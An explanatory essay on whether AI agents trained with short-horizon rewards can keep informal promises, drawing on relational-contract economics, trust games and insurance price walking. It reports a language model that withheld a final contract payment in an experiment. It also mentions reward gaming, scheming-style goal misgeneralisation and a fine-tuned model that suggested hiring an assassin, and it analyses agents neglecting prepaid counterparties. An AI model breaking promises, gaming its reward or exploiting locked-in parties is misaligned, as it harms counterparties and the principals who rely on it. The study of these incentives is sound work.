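# Can Myopically Rewarded AI Agents Sustain Long-Term Relationships and Reputations?

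## What is an unwritten long-term commitment, and what makes a reward myopic?

A relational contract is an understanding between trading partners that no court enforces, and that both keep because each values the future of the relationship. Kenya's rose exporters sell to foreign wholesalers under such contracts. At the start of a season, the two sides agree on a minimum volume and, in most cases, a price that stays constant through the year. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) point out that either side could easily cheat. The buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in poor condition, the exporter can claim otherwise, and the roses may spoil before anyone else can inspect them. Of the 74 producers they surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts included any terms on volumes, quality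 or delivery dates.

Exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices peak around Valentine's Day. *The value of international business relationships*, the two economists' plain-language summary in Microeconomic Insights, gives the example of a farmer who delivers roses to a European florist for $10,000 in a week when the auction would have paid $25,000. Nobody could have sued the farmer for switching to the auction. By delivering, the farmer gives up $15,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to the farmer. The economists apply the same reasoning to actual prices and value the average relationship at no less than 20 per cent of its yearly turnover.

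Companies have begun to give this sort of work to AI agents. A language-model agent is a large language model that has tools, memory and a goal, and acts over many steps. It can answer customers, order stock, pay suppliers and negotiate terms. It may ignore $15,000 of future goodwill if either the rewards its developers trained it with or the instructions its owner gives it leave out the future of the relationship. A reward is myopic if it omits some or all of an action's later consequences for the agent or for whoever it works for.

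### Contracts, reputations and the parties to them

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) distinguishes relational contracts from formal ones. The terms of a formal contract must be ones that the parties can specify in advance and a third party, such as a court, can verify afterwards. A relational contract can rest on things that only the two parties observe, or that would be impractical to specify in advance. Because no outsider can enforce it, a relational contract has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side values the future relationship enough not to renege.

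"Unwritten" is a slightly loose term, since some of these commitments fill gaps in long written contracts. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its union that still left important matters to informal agreement. Other commitments cover a large part of workers' pay. Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc welders, pays its workers a piece rate plus a bonus for such things as dependability, quality and cooperation. Gibbons and Henderson's *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012) reports that the average bonus over several decades roughly equalled a worker's piece-rate pay, yet no formula determines it, and management could in principle pay too little or nothing.

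A reputation is what others believe about an agent's likely conduct, based on its record. For the rose trade, Macchiavello and Morjaria define it as the buyers' beliefs about a seller's reliability. Reputation can make keeping a promise matter beyond the pair who made it, because a buyer who has never dealt with an exporter may still have heard how the exporter behaved last February.

An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation it represents, and deals with a counterparty, such as a customer, supplier or partner. The agent is then subject to two agreements, its promise to the counterparty and its reward. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likens the reward to an incomplete contract between the designer and the AI system, because no designer can specify in advance everything that should count. A gap in the reward can later lead the agent to break its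 promise to a counterparty who did not help design the reward.

### The trust game, with prices

The economist David Kreps reduced the problem to two moves. The first player either ends the relationship, which leaves both players with 0, or trusts the second. If trusted, the second player either honours the trust, which gives each player 1, or betrays it, which gives the second player 2 and the first −1. If the two meet only once, the second player does better by betraying. The first player can predict this and prefers 0 to −1, so chooses to end the relationship, and both miss out on a gain of 1.

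Repeating the game makes another outcome possible. The first player can keep trusting as long as the second honours that trust, and stop for good after one betrayal. If the future matters enough to the second player, honouring the trust becomes the better choice. Gibbons and Henderson prefer to call this assurance rather than trust, since the second player keeps a promise only because "things will go badly otherwise". The argument therefore applies to software without any assumption about its goodwill.

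In a version of the game with prices, a buyer pays an agent 10 in advance for a service worth 14 to the buyer. The agent can do good work at a cost of 6, or skimp at no cost and give the buyer nothing of value.

| What happens | Buyer's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer pays, the agent does good work | 14 − 10 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| The buyer pays, the agent skimps | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

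The agent earns its principal a profit of 4 by working honestly and 10 by cheating. Its temptation, the immediate gain from breaking the promise, is therefore 6. The agent's reward equals the principal's profit unless something makes the two differ.

Whether the extra 6 is worth taking depends on what the agent loses later. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, the 4 that the agent would earn from the same buyer next month is worth 3.6 today, and the 4 from the month after is worth 3.24. The factor can also include the chance that the relationship ends before the next period. If an agent values next month's money at 95 per cent of today's, and the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of leaving for unrelated reasons, δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Gibbons and Henderson represent both influences with an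 interest rate r, where δ = 1/(1 + r).

The continuation value of a relationship is what its future is worth to a party today. For the honest agent, it is the infinite sum 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + …, which has no last term because δ accounts for the chance that the relationship ends. An unwritten promise holds when the continuation value that cheating would destroy is greater than the immediate gain from cheating.

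### Four places where the future drops out

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) instead defines it as the unit of time that training directly pressures the model to optimise. This training can fail to account for the future of a relationship in several ways, which need different fixes.

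A low discount factor is the most literal form of myopic reward. The developer sets δ before training, and at δ = 0 the training favours whatever brings the most immediate reward, so 10 beats 4 whatever the buyer does next month. Some researchers choose this on purpose. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that limits learning to immediate rewards so that the model does not learn long schemes for gaming its score. An overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how much that step improved future prospects. An agent trained this way can learn to act for the long run even though its training optimises one step at a time. Whether δ = 0 produces a short-sighted agent therefore depends on whether the immediate reward already accounts for the future.

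The cutoff is more abrupt when an episode or evaluation ends early. The agent may give equal weight to every week up to the last one and none to anything after it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate catering contracts and carry them out over 11 weeks of alternating payment and production. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, typically withheld the final payment once the supplier had delivered all the goods. This makes sense within the game, because there is no week 12 and the last round of a repeated trust game is effectively a one-shot game. A real caterer would still be in business in week 12 and could refuse the customer's next order.

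**An agent can plan a year ahead and still be myopic if its reward metric omits the value of relationships.** Hadfield and Koh observe that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Suppose the agent with the prepaid service is rewarded for each new buyer it signs up over a full year, with no discounting. It may plan very well, advertising in spring for orders it expects in autumn and holding back spending in June to have money in November. But the 4 that a satisfied buyer would bring next month adds to the principal's profit and not to the count, and every hour the agent spends on good work leaves one less for recruiting.

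Lincoln Electric's piece rate alone would have much the same flaw, but the discretionary bonus makes up for it. A comparable bonus is harder to build into an automatic score because the terms of a relational contract are inherently hard for outsiders to verify, and whoever computes the reward is usually an outsider. So a measured score is most likely to miss the promises that most depend on a relational contract.

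Finally, a developer or owner can erase the agent's memory or change its identity between episodes. A support agent that starts every conversation without memory might promise a customer a replacement on Monday and have no record of the promise on Tuesday, so it would fail to deliver even if it were disposed to keep its word. If the agent's identity changes, the other party may not recognize it as the agent they dealt with before. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that has built up a good reputation, can exploit it by cheating once, and can then start again from a worse position, possibly under a new name. The easier and quicker it is to start again, the less the old reputation restrains the agent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises a similar worry that when people can start and terminate agents at will, the agents'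 promises may be cheap talk, which they can break without penalty.

In the prepaid service calculation, losing an identity lowers δ because it makes today's conduct less likely to affect tomorrow's trade. For long-lived personal assistants, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore treats the discount factor as something a designer can influence through how far the agent's identity continues from one period to the next. An early cut-off can also be represented through δ, which falls to zero on a known date. But a longer horizon doesn't fix a metric that omits relationships, because if a returning buyer adds 0 to the score, they still add 0 when δ is raised to 1.

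### The reward in training and the goal in the prompt

Training and prompts both direct a language-model agent, but only training uses a reward in the strict sense. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it, for instance towards answers that human raters score highly. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and these changes persist in every later use. Whoever deploys the agent then writes a prompt, such as an instruction to maximise this quarter's profit. The prompt changes only the model's input text, and the next user can replace it.

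Most experiments on language-model agents vary only the prompt. Sajja and colleagues instructed three already trained models to maximise utility, without training them further. The models broke their contracts substantially less often when the prompt also said that the interaction would repeat. This is good evidence that existing models respond to a time horizon described in the prompt. It is much weaker evidence about a model that was rewarded for short-term gains during training, which might respond differently to the same line or ignore it.

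A model also doesn't simply adopt its training reward as its goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and learns to want gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things it encountered in training. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for closing support tickets might end up aiming for closed tickets, or for satisfied customers, if the two always went together in training. Carlsmith does think it natural to expect goals close to the reward, which is a reason to take myopic rewards seriously. But "myopic" describes how developers score an agent, and in a new situation the agent can act more or less myopically than its reward would suggest. Hadfield and Koh cite a case from early 2025 in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also suggested hiring an assassin when a user complained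 about their spouse.

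## Why would an agent neglect a party whose contribution is already secured?

An agent that optimises a measured result puts its effort where it raises that result most. Once a customer has paid, a supplier has delivered or a partner has signed, the agent already has their contribution, and how well it treats them may no longer affect the result. Such parties are locked in, and the agent can neglect them without any ill will.

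### The same work before and after payment

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example pays the 10 only after inspecting the work. Good work costs the agent 6 and brings in 10, while skimping costs and brings in nothing. If the buyer pays in advance instead, the agent has the 10 whether it does good work or skimps.

| When the buyer pays | Agent's profit from good work | Agent's profit from skimping | Return on good work |
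|---|---|---|---|
| After inspection | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| In advance | 4 | 10 | −6 |

The service costs the same and is worth 14 to the buyer in both rows, but moving the payment date turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 6.

When there is a second buyer, the agent shifts its effort to that buyer. Suppose the cost of 6 represents six hours of work, and the agent has six hours left this week. One buyer has prepaid, and a new buyer will pay on inspection. Spending the six hours on the new buyer raises the week's takings by 10, while spending them on the prepaid buyer adds nothing, so the new buyer gets all six. If the agent's score is profit, it would neglect the prepaid buyer even with twelve free hours, because the second job would still cost 6 and earn nothing more. The agent would leave the other six hours idle, although using them for the prepaid buyer would create 14 of value at a cost of 6.

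If M is the measured result and eᵢ is the effort spent on party i, an optimiser shifts effort between parties until the last hour spent on each adds the same amount to M. When a party has already paid and its later conduct does not affect M, ∂M/∂eᵢ is zero at every level of effort, so the optimiser spends its time on any other party for whom an hour still raises M. The same applies to a supplier who delivers before being paid, which is why the language models in the catering experiment could gain by withholding the last payment. A customer who wants a refund is in a worse position, because paying the refund lowers M.

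Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found the same effect in a model of employees. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the worker's personal cost depends only on the total attention given. A higher bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. They give the example of teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Opponents of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. Some teachers may even cheat, as a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

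Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a bonus for one task becomes less desirable as the competing tasks become harder to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer has a good measure of output. But a fixed wage relies on people doing a decent job without a bonus, and an agent that cares only about its score would have no reason to work if its score were the same either way. The two economists also suggest restricting the competing activity. An owner could forbid the agent to recruit new buyers until it has filled its existing orders. That would free the six hours for the prepaid buyer, but an agent scored on profit could still leave them unused and save the 6.

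### Lock-in through investment and switching costs

Investing in a relationship also locks people in. Economists call it hold-up when one side sinks money into equipment or skills that are worth much less elsewhere and the other side then demands better terms.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate this incentive. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its working life, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than that. The owner is better off accepting, despite losing almost $2,000 a day on an investment nobody would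 have made on those terms. If there were no second customer nearby, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and the publisher could push for a cut of up to $3,000 a day.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher, for instance by alleging a breakdown when a newspaper is due out. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspaper publishers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally don't, because they can plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the country. Even when nobody acts on it, the fear of hold-up leads people to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise need and to avoid investments that would tie them to one partner.

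Many firms can bid for a contract, but the winner then controls assets specific to the deal and has an advantage over the losing bidders. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) cites the phrase in its survey of switching costs, the money and trouble it takes a customer to change supplier.

Suppose a buyer needs a service for two years, the going price is 10 a year, and switching suppliers costs the buyer 3. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to 13. Suppliers who foresee this will compete for the buyer by cutting the first-year price to as little as 7. Ignoring interest, the buyer then pays 20 in total, the same as without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and accept that it can be efficient to let hold-up happen and compensate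 the victim in advance.

Farrell and Klemperer doubt that early discounts usually make up for later high prices. Sellers may spend the expected gains on marketing instead of discounts. A low first price followed by a high one also gives customers the wrong signals about when to switch, and Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. Even so, their argument means that a high price for an existing customer does not prove that the seller has cheated anyone, because that customer may have paid less at the start.

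### Promises to workers in a takeover

A company may underpay its employees when they are young and promise, without putting it in a contract, to overpay them later, which gives them a reason to stay and learn the job. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argue that making such a promise raises the company's value, and that breaking it years later, when the company already has the employees' best work, can raise that value again.

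Shleifer and Summers argue that shareholders get workers and suppliers to believe these promises by appointing managers who will keep them even when it costs the company money. A hostile takeover, in which a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes, removes those managers. The new owner made no promises and can cut wages or drop suppliers. The sums can be large because wage bills are much bigger than profits. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm with a payroll of $70, an annual profit of $10 and a market value of $100. Overpaying its workers by 5 per cent would cost $3.50 a year and, if investors expected it to last, would reduce the firm's value by 35 per cent.

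Shleifer and Summers's main case is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. They put the premium over the earlier share price at between $300 million and $400 million. Icahn's agreement with the pilots cut their average pay of $90,000 by about 30 per cent. The machinists accepted a 15 per cent cut, and recruits on about half the pay replaced many flight attendants. Shleifer and Summers estimate that union members lost at least $200 million a year, which has a present value of $800 million at a discount rate of 25 per cent. After subtracting the value of the shares that employees received in return, they arrive at $600 million, about one and a half times the premium.

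Those figures are better evidence of a transfer than of a broken promise. Shleifer and Summers acknowledge that TWA does not strictly fit their theory, since its wages dated from a period of government regulation and its old managers seem to have resisted Icahn to save their own jobs. In a comment printed with the chapter, Williamson explains such wage cuts differently, arguing that managers in protected industries can avoid conflict by paying unions more than they need to. If that is what happened at TWA, the company owed its workers much less than $600 million in unwritten promises. Bengt Holmström, the other commentator, found the case convincing on the size of the transfer but called it weak evidence for a general rule.

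### What loyal customers paid for insurance

Insurance allows a cleaner test because insurers estimate what each policy will cost them in claims. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the British industry, compared those estimates with the prices of home and motor policies. Its interim market study report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), defined a customer's margin as the share of the premium left after expected claims. After adjusting for other observable differences, the report found that margins on customers of more than ten years were about 32 percentage points higher than on new customers for home insurance, and 25 points higher for motor. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

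Insurers call this price walking. They attract customers with a discount and raise the price at each renewal. Most firms in the sample predicted how likely each customer was to leave and aimed the increases at those least likely to leave. Their pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors, which could include a customer's web browser and the time of day they bought the policy.

These firms planned for the long term, and most of them estimated what a customer would be worth over the whole relationship. More than 90 per cent of customers who had stayed for ten years renewed again. A patient optimiser has good reason to charge these customers more, because it can expect to keep most of them anyway. So lengthening an agent's horizon protects a counterparty only if treating the counterparty badly would reduce the agent's reward within that horizon.

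For some customers, the early discounts did not make up for the later prices, although they do in the simplest models of switching costs. The customers who paid the highest margins tended to know least about how the pricing worked, and the FCA found little evidence that these less aware customers had paid less than others at the start. It found no link between margins and its estimates of individual switching costs, although it warned that such costs are hard to estimate. Many people seem to have stayed because they mistakenly believed they were already getting a good deal. Awareness had a modest effect on margins, at 6 percentage points in home insurance and only 1 point in motor.

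Nor did the regulator find evidence of excessive profits. Many firms used the higher margins from longstanding customers to balance losses on new ones, and the industry spent an estimated £2.3 billion a year on attracting business. **Money from the customers whom insurers had already won was helping to pay for the pursuit of those they had not.**

The regulator then banned the practice. The rules in the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) barred firms from quoting a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one from 1 January 2022. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), the FCA's own assessment, compared average prices before and after the ban.

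| Average price gap | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home: existing customers paid more than new ones by | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor: new customers paid more than existing ones by | £20.76 | £109.19 |

The motor figures are also an improvement, because renewing drivers are a lower risk on average and should pay less. The remaining gap in home insurance does not prove that price walking continues, because the FCA mostly found technical pricing errors or legitimate reasons for the difference when it investigated individual firms.

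The effect on overall prices is less certain. Chan and colleagues estimate that the reforms lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, which would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £1.7 billion for home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect for home insurance.

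An insurer that can no longer charge loyal customers more might instead give all its customers less, in ways that are harder to compare than price. The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues found stable claims payouts and higher cover limits, but also higher compulsory excesses in motor insurance, so drivers pay more of each claim themselves. They found no fall in the number of features in core policies and called their overall result on quality inconclusive. The consumer group Fairer Finance thought it strange that the regulator had distanced itself from the idea that the ban sped up the "hollowing out" of policies, and pointed to research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled.

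### Leaving, complaining and coming back

In the prepaid service, neglect saves the agent 6, so the agent does better with good work if neglect would provoke a reaction that costs it more than 6. A refund claim for the buyer's 10 is enough if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If bad work drives the buyer away, each lost purchase costs the agent 4, so two lost purchases outweigh the saving if the agent gives later profits full weight. The effect is the same if two strangers read a complaint and buy elsewhere.

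Klein and colleagues regard this loss of future business as a major reason firms can rely on informal agreements. The threat of it also helped some insurance customers. In the FCA's survey, 60 per cent of those who tried to negotiate got a lower price for the same cover. But only 25 per cent of home customers and 31 per cent of motor customers had tried, and the right to leave does little for customers who don't know they have a reason to use it.

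For the loss to deter an AI agent from neglect, it must also lower the agent's own reward. An agent rewarded only for signing up new buyers would lose no reward when an existing buyer left.

The argument also applies only to agents that optimise the measured result. Shleifer and Summers point out that people often behave well when nothing obliges them to. For example, travellers tip as much in restaurants they will never visit again as regular customers do. A language model may have learned similar habits from human writing or from its later training. Experiments have to establish whether it keeps those habits when its goal rewards neglect.

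### Breaking a promise and paying for it

Sometimes an agent should break its promise. If the cost of the prepaid job rises to 20 after the buyer has paid, doing work worth 14 would waste 6. Lawyers and economists call a breach efficient when performing the contract would cost more than it is worth and the party that breaks it compensates the other. How often an agent breaks its promises, and whether it breaks the right ones, depends on how much compensation it has to pay.

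| What the agent must pay if it does not do the work | Its profit from breaking the promise | It breaks the promise when the work costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The price, 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The full value of the work, 14 | −4 | 14 |

The last row is the only one in which the agent breaks its promise exactly when the work is not worth doing. A simple refund leaves the buyer without the expected gain of 4. It would also lead the agent to cancel the job at a cost of 12, even though doing it would have created a net gain of 2.

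Full compensation for breaking an unwritten promise is hard to arrange. The Kenyan farmer who could have earned an extra $15,000 at the auction might have paid the florist for the missing roses and still made more money. But no court would have set the amount, and only the florist knew how much an empty shop on Valentine's Day would cost. An agent scored on profit has an incentive to underestimate that loss.

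Even a breach that seems only to move money from one side to the other can destroy value. Shleifer and Summers imagine experienced flight attendants who earn $15 an hour, are worth $10 to their airline and could earn $5 elsewhere. A new owner could cut their pay to $9, and both sides would still be better off than if the attendants left. But the attendants don't know they are worth $10, so they may hold out for more and leave, and the airline then replaces them with recruits worth only $5.

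Shleifer and Summers also sketch three takeovers, each of which raises the share price by 25 per cent. The new owner of an oil company lays off 10,000 workers, who immediately find jobs at the same wage, and drops suppliers who can sell elsewhere without cutting their prices. At an airline, the gain comes from a 30 per cent wage cut. A tenth of the staff also lose their jobs and can find only much worse-paid work. At a third company, the new owner breaks promises of lifetime employment and closes factories that whole towns depend on, so local shops fail and workers at other firms begin to doubt their own employers. Shleifer and Summers judge that the first takeover leaves society better off, the second about equally well off and the third worse off.

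An agent that neglects one party to serve others is reallocating its effort sensibly if the neglected party can get the same thing elsewhere at no extra cost. The same may be true if the others gain more than that party loses and the agent compensates it for the loss. Compensation can come in advance, as a lower price, provided the customer understood what would follow. The agent is exploiting the party if its gain depends on the party having paid or invested first, on an understanding that the agent then breaks without compensation. A service agent increases its profit both when it skips a courtesy call to a satisfied customer to help someone with a burst pipe and when it abandons a prepaid order to chase a new buyer, but only the first is a good use of its time.

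## How much must the future matter for an unwritten promise to hold?

An unwritten promise holds if breaking it would cost the promiser at least as much later as it brings in now. In the prepaid service, the agent keeps an extra 6 when it skimps. Suppose the buyer pays 10 every month as long as the work has been good, and never pays again after one bad job. An agent that skimps then gives up a profit of 4 in every later month. Today that lost profit is worth V = 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … Multiplying V by δ gives the same series without its first term, so V − δV = 4δ, and V = 4δ/(1 − δ). The agent does good work if

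6 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.6. At δ = 0.5 the future is worth only 4 and the agent skimps. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 36, six times the temptation.

Few businesses discount future money heavily enough to push δ below 0.6, which would take an interest rate of about 67 per cent a month. But δ also includes the chance that the buyer comes back. If the agent's owner values next month's money at 99 per cent of today's, the promise fails once that chance drops below about 61 per cent. A restaurant that serves tourists can care a great deal about its long-term profits and still have little reason to feed any one tourist well, unless tourists tell other people about their meals.

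### Cheats who find new buyers or escape notice

An agent that cheats and loses a buyer may find others. If the search takes time, it might earn an average of 2 a month from new buyers, instead of the 4 it would have earned by working honestly for the old one. It then loses only 2 a month by cheating, and the smallest δ that keeps it honest rises to 0.75. If it could replace the buyer immediately on the same terms, it would lose nothing, and no value of δ would keep it honest.

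The threshold also rises to 0.75 if a cheating agent has nowhere else to go but the buyer notices only half the time, because that halves the expected loss from cheating. This can happen with a safety check or a data backup, which nobody relies on until something goes wrong. An agent that gets away with skimping can do it again next month, but that doesn't change the threshold, because at δ = 0.75 working honestly forever and skimping until caught are both worth 16.

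| What happens to an agent that skimps | It does good work if | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| It loses the buyer for good | 6 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ) | 0.60 |
| It loses the buyer but earns 2 a month elsewhere | 6 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ) | 0.75 |
| It loses the buyer only half the time, when the buyer notices | 6 ≤ ½ × 4δ/(1 − δ) | 0.75 |
| The buyer notices half the time, and the agent then earns 2 a month elsewhere | 6 ≤ ½ × 2δ/(1 − δ) | 0.86 |
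| It finds an equally good buyer at once | 6 ≤ 0 | None |

### What the two sides can lose between them

Economists have applied this reasoning to trade between firms since at least 1981. It also applies to jobs, where a court can rarely tell how well someone has worked. In *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, Bull (1987) used a simple model of the trade between a worker and an employer after hiring to prove that an agreement no court enforces can still produce the efficient amount of work. The employer keeps its word to protect its reputation inside the firm. Workers in the model have limited working lives and cannot leave for another employer, so each generation has to learn how the firm treated the one before.

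In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled a worker and a firm that live forever and can each leave the relationship. Both can see how good the work is, but a court can see only whether the firm employed the worker and what it paid. They proved that an agreement enforces itself if and only if it has no last date, each side does at least as well inside it as outside, and their combined discounted future gains at least cover the cost of doing the work.

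In the prepaid service, only the agent's future profit of 4 a month keeps it honest. The buyer also gains 4 a month, and splitting the payment lets the arrangement rely on that gain too. Suppose the price is still 10, but the buyer pays 7 in advance and promises the other 3 after inspecting the work, with no court to enforce either side's promise. The agent now earns 4 from good work and 7 from skimping, so its temptation is 3 instead of 6. The buyer is tempted too, because refusing the last payment saves 3. Each side compares 3 with a future worth 4δ/(1 − δ), so each keeps its promise if δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

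The buyer could also pay 14 in advance. The agent would then have 8 a month to lose, and the threshold would again be 0.43, but the buyer would gain nothing from the deal. No arrangement of payments can lower the threshold further. A payment gives one side exactly what it takes from the other, so their joint gain stays at 8 a month, and the cost of 6 must be no more than 8δ/(1 − δ). MacLeod and Malcomson found the same for severance pay and for deposits that a worker posts on joining, which only redistribute the gains. At δ = 0.9 the joint future gains are worth 72, so no unwritten understanding could get the agent to bear a cost of more than 72 in any one month.

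Baker and colleagues applied the same limit to the choice between employing someone and buying from an outside supplier. In their model, the two sides' combined temptation to break the promise can't exceed the present value of what the relationship adds over their best fallback. Ownership doesn't change that fallback, because the two sides can transfer ownership after a breach, but it changes the temptation. Suppose a part is worth 14 to a car maker and 8 to anyone else, and the car maker has promised to pay 12 for it. If an outside supplier owns the part, a car maker that breaks the promise still has to haggle for it. Splitting the difference between 8 and 14 gives a price of 11, so breaking the promise saves only 1. If the supplier is an employee, the car maker already owns the part and can save the whole 12 by not paying.

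Outside suppliers are also tempted to break their promises when prices elsewhere jump, as they do for Kenyan roses in February. If the part becomes worth 12 to someone else, the supplier can get 13 by haggling, and so gains 1 by refusing to sell at the promised 12. Baker and colleagues therefore expect firms to bring production in-house when outside prices vary widely. They also show that a mediocre market can prevent a better relationship, because if both sides can fall back on the market after a broken promise, they may have too little to lose by breaking it.

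A similar problem arises when it is easy to start again with someone new. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment: Thirty Years On* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023) describes a model by Carmichael and MacLeod in which strangers meet, talk, trade and may then part. If leaving is free, the best plan is to promise cooperation, cheat and move on. An expensive gift at the start of each relationship removes the advantage of cheating, provided the gift costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. In the prepaid service, an agent that could replace its buyer at once would stay honest at δ = 0.75 if starting each new relationship cost it 8, because 8 next month is worth 6 today.

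Stopping all trade after the agent cheats would hurt the buyer as well, so the two have good reason to forgive and start afresh. If the agent expects forgiveness, the threat to stop trading no longer deters it. MacLeod and Malcomson credit Eric van Damme with a solution, which Jonathan Levin applied to relational contracts in 2003. The two sides keep trading after a breach, but on terms that give all the later gains to the injured party. For example, the buyer could pay the agent only its cost of 6, and only after inspecting the work. The agent would lose the same 4 a month as if the buyer had left, but the work would still create 8 a month, so the buyer would have a reason to carry out the punishment. This solution depends on both sides being indifferent to risk, and it may fail if one is not.

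Levin also modeled a buyer who can't see how hard the supplier tries, only the results, which depend partly on luck. The best contract then has just two levels of pay, one for results above a certain bar and one for results below it. The value of the relationship limits the gap between the two levels, so the best contract uses the whole gap and sets the bar where it gives the strongest incentive. In another version of the model, only the supplier knows what the work costs this month. If the relationship is worth too little to support the ideal quality, the best contract may set the same quality over a wide range of costs.

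### A known last month

Suppose both sides know that their twelfth month of trade will be the last. In month 12 the agent has no later profit to lose, so it would skimp. The buyer foresees this and doesn't pay. That leaves the agent with no later profit to lose in month 11 either, so it would skimp then too, and again the buyer doesn't pay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the two never trade, although twelve honest months would have given each of them 48. Game theorists call this backward induction. The result is the same for a thousand months, which is why MacLeod and Malcomson assumed in 1989 that both sides live forever.

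This unravelling doesn't happen when the end is random. If the relationship has a 60 per cent chance of continuing after each month, however long it has already lasted, the agent faces the same expected future every time and has no known last month to reason back from. If the agent doesn't otherwise discount money, δ is 0.6, which is just enough for the promise to hold, even though such a relationship lasts only two and a half months on average. The same promise would fail in a relationship that was certain to last a hundred months and then stop.

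The chance that the relationship will end at random does not sustain the promise if everyone knows the relationship cannot continue past month 12, because the reasoning then starts from month 12 as before.

People cooperate even though they do not live for ever, and even in games with a known end. One explanation is that organisations outlive their members. MacLeod and Malcomson's 2023 paper cites Jacques Crémer's work on how people with limited careers can sustain cooperation in an organisation that might last indefinitely. A second explanation, from David Kreps and three co-authors in 1982, is that some players are disposed to cooperate. If the others cannot tell who those players are, even a selfish player may benefit from acting like one for most of the game. MacLeod and Malcomson object that the predictions of this second explanation depend on the mix of types in the population, which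 is usually unobservable.

### An agent that gives the future no weight

At δ = 0, the right-hand side of 6 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ) is zero, and it would still be zero if the buyer were worth 4 million a month. Splitting the payment doesn't help if the buyer also has δ = 0, because the buyer would refuse to pay the last 3 and the agent would expect that. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, where quality can vary, the best quality that an unwritten agreement can support falls as δ falls. When both sides have something else worth doing, trade stops altogether before δ reaches zero. They note that high interest rates or the risk that a government will seize a firm's assets can have this effect on human businesses.

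The conclusion that no promise holds at δ = 0 depends on both sides having the same discount factor. Suppose only the agent ignores the future, and a patient buyer pays 3 in advance and 7 after inspection. The agent does good work because it earns 4 this month that way and only 3 by skimping. The buyer is now the one tempted to break the promise, by keeping the 7. Doing so would lose the buyer 4 a month in future, so the buyer will pay if the buyer's own δ is at least 0.64.

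The model also includes only monetary payoffs. An agent that valued keeping its word at 6 or more would do the prepaid job even at δ = 0, and so would one whose immediate reward included an estimate of the buyer's future business. The calculation further assumes that punishment comes only in later periods, which δ discounts. If the buyer could cancel and recover the 10 before the agent's score for the month became final, the loss would fall within the agent's horizon. A court that could verify the quality of the work would have the same effect, though the promise would then no longer be a relational contract.

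Finally, the condition shows which promises a perfect optimiser would keep, and a trained model may not be one.

### What people do in repeated games

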